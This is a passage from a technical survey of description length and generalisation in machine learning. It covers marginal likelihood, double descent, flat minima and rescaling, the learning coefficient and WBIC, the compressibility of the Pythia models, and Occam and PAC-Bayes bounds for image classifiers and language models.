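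The term for m = n uses no training data, and 10% of the terms use less than 5% of the data on average. Fong and Holmes fitted polynomials to 100 points from a straight line. With a prior variance of 1 on the coefficients, the marginal likelihood favoured the line over a constant by 2.6 nats, but with a variance of 10,000 it favoured the constant by 2.0 nats. They suggest training on some of the data before scoring starts. When 10 points were used this way, the score favoured the line by about 3 nats under either prior.

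*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the marginal likelihood by arguing that, through PAC-Bayes bounds, a high value also guarantees good predictions on new data. Such a guarantee limits how bad a model can be, but it doesn't rank models correctly, since a model with a weaker guarantee may still predict better. The primer considers the debate far from settled. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, a post on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, questions how applicable and effective the conditional marginal likelihood is in deep learning. In the experiments by Lotfi and colleagues, the ordinary validation loss of the Bayesian average also correlated positively with accuracy, so it is unclear how much the conditional version adds when validation data are available.

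The early terms can also distinguish between models with almost the same held-out loss. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, made colour images by placing one handwritten digit in each of the red, green and blue channels, and always used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 examples, networks that saw one, two or all three channels had almost the same held-out loss, but the prequential code was about 300 nats shorter for the network that saw only red. Most of this difference arose during the first 2,000 or so examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant digits.

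## Measuring complexity when parameters are redundant

BIC and the large-sample formula for parametric complexity both add about ½ ln n nats to the code length for each parameter. This assumes that changing any parameter changes the model's predictions, but in a neural network many parameter changes have no effect on them. Swapping two hidden units in a layer along with their weights leaves the function the same, so a layer of 100 hidden units has about 10^158 equivalent orderings. Many networks also use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function the same. Each ReLU therefore adds at least one degree of freedom that no amount of data can determine.

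### Double descent

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to test error. In the classical picture, test error falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as it overfits. In double descent, test error peaks near the smallest size at which the model can fit the training data exactly, then falls again for larger models.

Linear regression shows why. With as many features as data points, exactly one set of coefficients fits the data perfectly, and those coefficients usually have to be very large to match the noise. With more features, many sets fit perfectly, and least squares software usually returns the one with the smallest coefficients. The table gives the expected squared error on new data, excluding the unavoidable noise, for models fitted to 100 data points with independent standard normal features and noise variance 1. Only the first 50 features affect the outcome, and their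 squared true coefficients sum to 1.

| Features | Error from fitting noise | Error from missed signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

In this example, the second descent only brings the error back down to 1.00, the same as always guessing zero.

Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020) simulated this setting in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* and found the peak in test error with least squares. With well-tuned ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the coefficients, there was no peak, and the test error followed the classical U-shape, with its minimum at the true number of features. They suggest that double descent comes from using a poor estimator on an ill-posed problem.

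### A description length for over-parameterised linear models

If there are at least as many features as data points, linear regression can usually fit any dataset perfectly, so the sum that defines the NML code is infinite. Dwivedi and colleagues avoid this with a luckiness function based on the ridge penalty, which gives large coefficients less weight. They allow a separate penalty for each independent direction in the data, and choose the penalties to minimise the expected excess code length relative to a code based on the true source.

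Let X be the matrix of features, ρᵢ the eigenvalues of XᵀX, wᵢ the true coefficient along the i-th eigenvector, and σ² the noise variance. The best penalty for direction i is σ²/wᵢ², and the expected excess is

½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢwᵢ²/σ²).

The sum has one term per feature or per data point, whichever are fewer. The receiver also needs the penalties, which take ½ Σ ln(σ²/wᵢ²) nats in their scheme. Adding the two and dividing by the number of data points n gives their complexity measure:

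MDL-COMP = (1/2n) Σ ln(ρᵢ + σ²/wᵢ²).

For independent normal features, MDL-COMP grows roughly linearly with the number of features d while d is below n, because every feature adds a term. Above n, the number of terms is fixed and the measure grows only as about ½ ln d, so a tenfold increase in features adds about 1.15 nats per data point. If the overall size of the true coefficients is fixed, all of this growth comes from describing the penalties, since the expected excess stays bounded. The logarithmic rate therefore depends partly on a coding convention, which omits the bits needed to state each penalty to a given precision.

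The expected excess also limits the prediction error. With the best penalties, the expected squared error at the training inputs is at most 2σ²/n times the excess in nats. (The printed theorem omits the 2.)

MDL-COMP requires the true coefficients, so Dwivedi and colleagues derived a practical criterion for choosing a single ridge penalty from data. On real datasets, the criterion tended to beat cross-validation when training data were scarce, and it needs only one fit per candidate penalty. When they predicted brain activity from video clips, it did about as well as leave-one-out cross-validation. Plotting test error against MDL-COMP instead of the number of features does not remove the double descent peak, because MDL-COMP also rises with every added feature. MDL-COMP covers only linear and kernel methods, so deep networks need another approach.

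### Flat minima

One way to measure complexity is to count the bits of precision the weights need. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½hw² for a single weight w, and we can tolerate a small increase t. Any value within √(2t/h) of the minimum is then good enough. If the curvature h is 100 times larger, this interval is 10 times narrower, and specifying a value inside it takes about 3.3 more bits.

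Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, built a training method on this idea, which they developed further in *Flat Minima* (1997). A flat minimum is a large connected region of weights with nearly constant error. For each weight setting with acceptable training error, they considered the largest box around it in which the error stays acceptable. If the box extends a distance Δwᵢ in the direction of weight i, describing the weights takes

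−Σ log₂ Δwᵢ

bits, up to a constant. Their method minimises the training error plus a multiple of an approximation to this length. They argued that flat minima correspond to simple networks and therefore to little overfitting. They also saw it as an advantage that the method does not depend on a good prior for the weights, as Hinton and van Camp's does.

In one experiment, networks learned from 200 noisy points to tell whether a point's x-coordinate was positive. The best possible error rate was 9.27%. Over ten pairs of networks with the same starting weights, ordinary training exceeded this rate by an average of 1.22 percentage points, and the flat-minimum method exceeded it by 0.08. The flat-minimum method also switched off all but one hidden unit and ignored the irrelevant y-coordinate, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from flatness and how much from having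 fewer active units.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used the rescaling of ReLU networks to show that common measures of flatness do not determine how well a network generalises. A model that predicts w₁w₂x has the same rescaling symmetry. If its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the curvatures in the two weight directions add up to w₁² + w₂² at any minimum. This sum is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function and so have the same test error.

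Dinh and colleagues examined three definitions of flatness for ReLU networks:

- The volume of the connected region with nearly constant loss is infinite at every minimum, because rescaling extends the region without limit. All minima are then equally flat.
- The curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), can be as large as we like. Rescaling the layers turns any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into an equivalent one with the desired curvature.
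- The largest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum is also easy to raise. Shrinking the first layer enough brings the minimum within that distance of a network whose first-layer weights are all zero, which gives the same output for every input.

Dinh et al. (2017) could not show the same problem for a version of the distance-based measure that searches only a random subspace. They did show that, outside ReLU networks, a suitable reparameterisation can make almost any minimum flatter or sharper than another.

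Counting bits of precision can also give different description lengths for the same function. Suppose a ReLU has 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. The incoming weights' tolerances double, which saves 100 bits, and the outgoing weights' tolerances halve, which adds 10. The description is therefore 90 bits shorter, and repeating the step saves another 90. This happens because −log₂ Δw leaves out the range from which the receiver must pick the weight. A code built from a fixed prior uses more bits for very large weights, so the savings eventually stop. Dinh and colleagues trace the contradiction to this omission, since the KL divergence in the original Bayesian argument does not depend on the choice of parameters but flatness does.

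Some researchers have responded with measures that rescaling cannot change. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information to measure distances by how much the model's predictions change. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats weight settings as one point if they are related by rescaling or swapping hidden units, and proves links between generalisation and flatness in the resulting space.

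Invariance removes the contradiction, but it doesn't make flatness a good predictor of test error. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another scale-invariant measure, calls invariance necessary but not sufficient. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found a clear positive correlation between invariant sharpness and generalisation only in restricted settings, such as one type of network on CIFAR-10 with a particular combination of data augmentations. The correlation disappeared when the comparison included all models. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found both sharp and flat models that generalised perfectly on synthetic tasks.

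### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Let K(w) be the KL divergence from the source to the model with parameters w. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings with K(w) ≤ ε, within a bounded parameter space. If K is smooth enough to equal its own power series near every point, then for small ε

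V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) starts with a single parameter w and K = w². The settings with K ≤ ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = ½. A class with d parameters is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible. A regular class has λ = d/2 and m = 1, and redundant parameters make λ smaller than d/2.

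Take two parameters, each between −1 and 1:

- If K = w₁² + w₂², the near-optimal settings form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.
- If K = w₁²w₂², they form a cross along the two axes, with area 4√ε(1 + ½ ln 1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2.

For ε = 10⁻⁶, the cross has about 10,000 times the area of the disc.

A model that predicts w₁w₂x has K = w₁²w₂², up to a constant factor, when the true output is pure noise. If the true output is x plus noise, the best settings lie on the smooth curve w₁w₂ = 1, and λ is still ½ but m is 1. In a class with redundant parameters, complexity therefore depends on the source as well as the class.

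Rescaling the parameters does not affect λ, because a smooth, invertible change of parameters multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two positive limits. This can change c but not the exponent λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof of this for the local learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025) introduced this local version, which uses only the volume near one minimum, in *The Local Learning Coefficient* because training rarely finds the best parameters overall.

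However, λ also leaves out the differences in curvature that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted to count. A hundredfold increase in curvature along one direction changes only c, which adds 2.3 nats to the code length at any sample size. Equivalent orderings of the hidden units also just multiply the volume by a constant. Differences in λ matter more with large samples because their effect on code length grows with ln n.

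### A two-part code for redundant parameters

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned the volume formula into a two-part code:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, such that every member of the class is within KL divergence ε of one on the list.
2. They give each distribution on the list a probability roughly equal to the share of parameter space that comes within ε of it. Naming a distribution then takes minus the logarithm of that share.
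3. The sender finds the maximum likelihood distribution, names the closest one on the list, and encodes the data with it.

The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. As with Rissanen's grid of parameter values, a finer list would barely shorten the code for the data. A tolerance g times coarser adds about g nats to the code for the data but shortens the name of the parameter value by only a multiple of ln g.

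Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume formula gives the redundancy, which is the number of extra nats compared with a code built for the true source:

R = λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term.

For a million data points, ln n is 13.8 and ln ln n is 2.6. Ignoring constants, the redundancy is 13.8 nats for the disc example and 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 nats for the cross example. With the exact areas, naming a distribution takes 14.1 nats for the disc and 4.8 for the cross. Two regular parameters would give 13.8 nats, so counting parameters is correct for the disc but overstates the redundancy of the cross by a factor of about three.

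The balance between fit and complexity can also change within one network as the data grow. Near a minimum, the total code length for n items is roughly n times the loss plus λ ln n. Suppose one minimum has λ = 20 and another has λ = 30 but a loss that is 0.001 nats lower per item. The simpler minimum gives the shorter code up to about 117,000 items, and the more complex one does after that.

### Watanabe's WBIC

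The marginal likelihood leads to the same λ ln n term. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) notes that this is why AIC and BIC are not valid for models with redundant parameters. Replacing d/2 with λ in BIC is not enough, because λ depends on the unknown source and theorists know its value for only a few types of model.

Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) introduces WBIC, which can be computed without knowing λ. WBIC is the average total log loss on the training data when parameters are drawn from a tempered posterior (the kind SafeBayes uses) with power η = 1/ln n. To see why it works, suppose m = 1. The volume formula implies that the amount of parameter space with K close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The tempered posterior weights it by roughly e^(−nηε), which makes the average of K equal to λ/(nη). Over n items,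 the expected excess loss is λ/η = λ ln n. WBIC is therefore approximately the total loss of the best parameters plus λ ln n, which for a regular class is half of BIC.

We can check this on the two examples by using K instead of a noisy training loss, with a uniform prior on the square. At n = 1,000,000, WBIC gives a complexity of 13.8 nats for the disc and 5.9 for the cross. The exact values from the marginal likelihood are 14.1 and 5.0. WBIC detects the redundancy, but its estimate for the cross, where m = 2, is about a nat too high.

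WBIC takes much less computation than the marginal likelihood because it needs samples at only one power of the likelihood. Errors of a few nats can remain even with a lot of data, since the formula for its expected value in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) leaves a bounded term unspecified. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) reports further difficulties with large samples and proposes a criterion that uses learning coefficients where they are known.

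### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether networks with larger learning coefficients are harder to compress. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. For each model, they studied checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000.

The local learning coefficient at trained weights w* was estimated with a noisy form of gradient descent that samples nearby weights from a tempered posterior. The estimate is nη times the average increase in loss from w* to the sampled weights, which comes from solving the relation behind WBIC for the coefficient. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

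Their main test was quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in log loss within 0.5. This is a generous tolerance. If the loss is in nats, the typical probability of the correct next token can fall by 39%.

Checkpoints with larger estimated coefficients needed more values. For each model, a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation among the fitted checkpoints (R² ≥ 0.98). The fits left out some checkpoints where the relation was not linear, and quantisation failed altogether at step 90,000 for two of the small models.

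The theory predicts a slightly different relation. If the volume of a rounding cell must not exceed V(ε), the number of bits per weight should be about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε),

so the logarithm of the number of values should be linear in λ. The reported fits are linear in the number itself. Over a narrow range both can look straight. The predicted size is also far off. The estimated coefficients were in the hundreds, and with λ = 500 and 6.9 billion weights, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of the effect, but not the formula.

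Results for other kinds of compression were less regular. In factorisation, the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones and measured how many parameters had to remain. This number mostly rose with the estimated coefficient, but levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected trend, while noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated pattern. Removing attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, gave curves too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

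Training time may confound all of these comparisons. The estimated coefficient rises during training for most of the models, and plots of compressibility against training step look much like those against the coefficient. Anything else that grows steadily during training could produce a similar correlation. A stronger test would compare networks with the same amount of training and the same loss but different coefficients.

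The estimates are uncertain because nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer, the type of network used in Pythia and most other language models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* applies the estimator to deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which theoretical values exist. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier bound can be far from known values even for three-layer networks. The Pythia estimates also depend on the power η. The theoretically justified choice, 1/ln n, gave unstable results, so Urdshals and colleagues used another value and compared only checkpoints of the same model.

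The redundancy theorem requires the source to belong to the model class and the data to be independent. No one expects a Pythia model to match the source of web text exactly, and the words in a text depend on one another. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each block of text that fits in the model's context as one independent item, which is reasonable for initial training on web text but doesn't cover later fine-tuning. The theorem also doesn't describe how training finds the model's weights. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the geometry behind λ predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

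## How a short description bounds the test error

A predictor that has a short description and makes few errors on a large training set will probably make few errors on new data. The proof takes three steps and applies regardless of how training found the predictor.

### The Occam bound

Let R(h) be the error rate of a predictor h on new data from the source, and R̂(h) its error rate on n independent training examples. Let L(h) be the length in bits of h's codeword in some prefix code for predictors. Let δ be the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, such as 0.05.

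1. Start with one predictor that we choose before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, R(h) exceeds R̂(h) by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²).
2. Divide the allowed failure probability among all predictors, giving h the share δ2^(−L(h)). Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives each predictor its own limit. Longer codewords mean smaller shares and looser limits.
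3. Add up the shares. The probability that at least one predictor exceeds its limit is at most Σ δ2^(−L(h)), which is at most δ by the Kraft inequality.

With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √([L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2n)

for every predictor at once. This includes the one that training returns, even though training used the data to choose it. The result is known as the Occam bound, after Occam's razor.

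The table gives the limit on the gap between new and training error for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence.

| Description length | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (one predictor fixed in advance) | 0.005 |
| 500 bits | 0.06 |
| 5,000 bits | 0.19 |
| 50,000 bits | 0.59 |
| 32 million bits | 14.9 |

The last row is a network with a million parameters at 32 bits each. Its bound is above 1, which makes it vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 when the description is about 144,000 bits long, or 2.9 bits per training example. Halving the bound requires about four times as many examples or a description a quarter as long.

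Predictors with few training errors have better guarantees. If R(h) is above ε, the chance of getting all n examples right is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The same three steps then show that a predictor with no training errors satisfies

R(h) ≤ [L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / n.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. With 5,000 bits and 50,000 examples, the bound limits the test error to 6.9%. Between these two cases, a sharper inequality limits D(R̂‖R), the KL divergence between two coins with probabilities of heads R̂ and R, to the same right-hand side. For a training error of 2%, it limits the test error to 12.0%, compared with 20.6% from the square-root formula.

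### Why the code must come first

The bound works because at most 2^k predictors have codewords of k bits or fewer. For k = 5,000, this is about e^3,466 predictors. For each one, the probability that its training error is at least 0.19 below its test error is at most e^(−3,469), so the probability that this happens for any of them is at most 5%.

The bound also holds for a complicated source. If no short predictor fits the labels, the bound is high because the training error is high. The proof works for any prefix code, including one that gives its shortest codewords to networks with absurd weights. Such a code is useless in practice because those networks don't fit the data.

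But we must fix the code before seeing the data. If we chose the codeword "1" for a network after it had memorised 50,000 coin flips, the formula would bound its error on new data at 0.6%, while the true error would be 50%. Hoeffding's inequality fails here because both the network and its codeword depend on the data.

We can still make choices after seeing the data if the description includes them. Trying eight combinations of settings and keeping the best adds three bits. We must also state the length of the compressed file, which adds about 2 ln l nats for a file of l bits. Anything fixed before training, including the architecture and the random starting weights, adds nothing, so we only need to describe how the trained weights differ from the starting ones.

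### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound applies to a list of separate predictors, but network weights vary continuously. PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester introduced in 1999, apply to a randomised predictor that draws new weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let P be a prior over the weights, fixed before training. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

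E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R̂] + √([D(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)] / 2(n − 1)),

where E_Q is the average over weights drawn from Q and the divergence is in nats.

To prove this, let Δ(h) be the amount by which R(h) exceeds R̂(h), or zero if it doesn't.

1. For a single h, Hoeffding's inequality implies that exp(2(n − 1)Δ²) averages at most n over possible training sets.
2. The average over both P and training sets is then also at most n, because P does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the average over P is at most n/δ on the training set we actually have.
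3. For any function f, E_Q[f] ≤ D(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f]. This follows from the concavity of the logarithm, like the proof that KL divergence is never negative. Taking f = 2(n − 1)Δ² shows that the average of 2(n − 1)Δ² under Q is at most D(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ).
4. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so dividing by 2(n − 1) and taking the square root gives the bound.

D(Q‖P) is the net code length of weights drawn from Q, by the bits-back argument. If Q always returns the same predictor h, and P(h) = 2^(−L(h)), the divergence is L(h) ln 2 and the result is the Occam bound, apart from an extra ln n. If many nearby weight settings work about equally well, Q can be wide, and the code length is shorter than for any precise setting. With the best prior, the average of the KL term over training sets is the mutual information between the data and the weights. This result is Catoni's,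 and *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (Khribch and Alquier, 2026) extends it to statistical estimation.

When an algorithm outputs exact real-valued weights, the KL term can be infinite for every prior. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, give the example of an algorithm that returns the average of its data. Its output can be any real number, and no prior can give every real number a positive probability. They avoid the infinite term by splitting the data into blocks and measuring how much the output depends on each block alone. Their bound limits only the expected gap between training and test error, and they demonstrate it only on this example. For neural networks, researchers instead round the weights or add noise to them.

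### Bounds for image classifiers

For a long time, bounds on the error of realistic neural networks were vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first useful ones for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They first used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of data, to train networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then replaced each weight with a normal distribution and adjusted the means and variances to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was also normal, centred on the random starting weights.

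The resulting bounds were between 16% and 22%. For one network with 471,000 parameters, the KL term was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, while storing the weights at 32 bits each would take 15 million bits. The noisy network's training error was 2.8%, and the bound on its test error was 16.1%. Much of the improvement came from the sharper inequality, since the square-root formula would have given a bound of about 24.5%.

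The measured test error of the noisy networks was about 3%, so the bounds were five to six times the actual error. The bounds also don't apply to the original networks, which had test errors between 1.3% and 1.8%.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed networks with methods engineers use to fit them onto small devices. They removed most of the weights, rounded the rest to a few shared values, and measured the compressed size. They also added noise to the remaining weights and subtracted the bits this saved. For an MNIST network with 431,000 parameters, the size after this subtraction was 6.23 KiB and the bound on test error was 46%, compared with a 90% error rate for guessing among ten digits.

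Their main result was for ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The net size was 350 KiB and the bound on test error was 96.5%, only slightly better than the 99.9% error of a random guess. After pruning, the network misclassified about 40% of validation images. With a description this long, the square-root formula would give more than 100%, so a non-vacuous result again depended on a sharper inequality.

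Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, designed the training itself to produce short descriptions. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix, and w is a much shorter list of numbers. Training changes only w. For MNIST, w had 1,000 entries, each rounded to one of seven learned values. Arithmetic coding then stored the whole description in 0.38 KB, about 3,100 bits.

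The bounds on test error were 11.6% for MNIST, 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and about 94% for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 bound is high only partly because the inequality is loose. The bound and the compressed size of 1.2 KB imply that the compressed network misclassified roughly 30% of its training images. More precise weights would have fitted the images better but made the description longer.

Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1%. The prior can include what the network learned from ImageNet because those weights do not depend on the CIFAR-10 training data. The bound then applies only to what the network learned from CIFAR-10.

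A related technique is to train the prior on part of the dataset and compute the bound on the rest. This gave an error bound of 16.6% for CIFAR-10, but the best result came from training the prior on 80% of the images and changing nothing afterwards. The bound was then just an estimate of the error on the remaining 20%. Lotfi and colleagues therefore argue that such bounds do not explain generalisation, since all the learning happens before the stage that the bound describes.

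### Bounds for language models

Language models add two difficulties. Words in a document depend on one another, and log loss has no upper limit, whereas Hoeffding's inequality needs independent quantities within a fixed range. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each document as one independent example and measured its average log loss per token, a token being a word or part of a word. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform guess:

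p_mixed = (1 − α) p_model + α/V,

where V is the number of possible tokens. With α = 0.1 and about 50,000 tokens, no prediction can cost more than 18.9 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to any prediction. The Occam bound then applies after we multiply the square root by the range of the loss.

They trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on web text. Their method, SubLoRA, combines a random subspace with low-rank updates, which are products of two small matrices. The table compares, in bits per token, SubLoRA with each technique alone and with ordinary training.

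| Training method | Bound | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank updates only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guess | – | 15.62 |

The SubLoRA bound is only 1.6 bits above the measured loss, but the model is poor and often writes ungrammatical text. Ordinary training gave by far the best model but also by far the worst bound. Larger SubLoRA models had slightly better bounds, such as 12.01 bits for a model with 849 million parameters.

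Treating each document as one example wastes data, since a document may contain thousands of tokens. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound whose sample size is the number of tokens. Given the preceding text, the difference between the expected and actual loss on the next token averages zero. The running sum of these differences is therefore a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits its size much as Hoeffding's does for independent examples.

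This allowed much milder compression. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, using publicly available versions with two to four bits per weight. These models write good text, unlike the ones in the earlier work. At two bits per weight, the largest takes 140 billion bits, and the dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens. The square root in the bound is then about 0.2, so the penalty is about a fifth of the range of the loss, or at least 3 bits per token.

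However, the guarantee only limits the loss on a new next token drawn after each context in the dataset, and doesn't cover new contexts. To test whether this loss is still informative, Lotfi and colleagues used a LLaMA model to generate alternative next tokens. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, the loss on these tokens had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks. This correlation is encouraging, but models that differ greatly in size would rank similarly on many measures.

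Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the token-level bound for models whose size and data give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Such models have about one parameter for every 20 training tokens, whatever their size. With b bits per parameter, the description length per token is therefore about

C = (b ln 2)/20 nats.

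The bound on the test loss of a rounded and smoothed copy is the original model's training loss plus

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by rounding,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies around the value the model expects. With three bits per parameter and 50,000 possible tokens, they estimate these terms at 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats. The total is 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2. A uniform guess has a loss of 10.8 nats, so the bound is far from vacuous. With the same figures, the square-root formula would add about 3 nats.

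Even 1.8 nats is far too large. For models that see each training token about once, the actual gap is usually extremely small compared with the loss.

The bound also gives a reason why larger models might have smaller gaps. As models grow, their losses vary less and rounding does less harm. But in the example, these two effects account for only about 0.13 of the 1.8 nats. For the bound to shrink much further, larger models must need fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues argue that they do, because the information a model takes in during training grows more slowly than its number of parameters.

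### Do these bounds explain generalisation?

In their work on images, Lotfi and colleagues argue that compression alone can explain many facts about how networks generalise. For example, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had better bounds on CIFAR-10 than fully connected networks with the same number of parameters. The convolutional networks lost this advantage when the researchers shuffled the pixels, which destroys the patterns the filters detect. Networks designed to treat an image and its rotated copies alike were more compressible on rotated digits but not on ordinary ones. In these cases, description length and generalisation changed together.

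Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-authored all four papers above by Lotfi, Finzi and their colleagues, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that a flexible model class does no harm if it comes with a soft preference for simple solutions, and that PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds already describe this situation. On this view, a network that can memorise noise can still generalise well on structured data, because the bound depends on the solution the network reaches rather than on everything it could represent.

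Bounds based on short descriptions are a good answer to the old objection that networks have too many parameters to generalise, but they explain less well why one network does better than another. The CIFAR-10 bounds favour networks with slightly more parameters than training images, although larger networks usually generalise better. The GPT-2 bounds rank the best model last.

Nagarajan and Kolter raised a deeper problem in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They studied bounds that hold for every predictor in a set at once, including sets that contain only the predictors training is likely to return. In one example, each input has a few coordinates that reveal the label and a great many that contain random noise. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent learns the useful coordinates but also picks up traces of the noise from the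 training inputs. These traces barely affect its predictions on new inputs, whose noise is unrelated, so the test error is close to zero.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a new dataset that is just as probable as the original. On this dataset, the stored traces push every prediction the wrong way, so the classifier gets every label wrong. A bound that limits the difference between training and test error in both directions must therefore allow a difference of nearly 1.

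The same example shows that a predictor can generalise almost perfectly without having a short description, which limits what the Occam bound can explain. Hoeffding's inequality bounds deviations in both directions, so if the classifier had a short codeword, a dataset on which it failed completely would be extremely improbable. Since the reversed dataset is not improbable, the classifier almost certainly needs at least about 2.9 bits per training example, the length at which the bound becomes vacuous.

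Deleting the noise weights would give a classifier with a much shorter description and the same low test error. Compression bounds use this kind of replacement, so they can succeed where a bound on the exact trained network fails. But they explain the performance of the compressed copy, and we still need evidence that the original behaves like it. That evidence is fairly good for Dziugaite and Roy's digit classifiers, where noise raised the test error by only about two percentage points. It is poor for GPT-2, where the compressed model's loss was more than twice the original's. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether a bound on a compressed network can be extended to the uncompressed one.

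Even a tight bound would not explain why training found a simple solution. The random-subspace experiments are weak evidence about this because the researchers restricted training to solutions with short descriptions. The experiments show that such solutions exist and fit reasonably well, but not that ordinary training tends to find them. The best MNIST bounds were 11.6% with SGD and 11.2% with training on the full dataset at every step, so the randomness of SGD does not seem necessary for finding compressible solutions within the subspace.

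Dziugaite and Roy provide somewhat more direct evidence, because they started from networks that SGD had trained without such a restriction. Minimising the bound moved the weights only slightly compared with the width of the final distribution, so the original solutions already lay in a large region of good solutions. With random labels, the weights moved much further and the bound was vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy leave open whether SGD necessarily finds such regions or whether some feature of the data makes them easy to find.

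## How far trained networks compress their training labels

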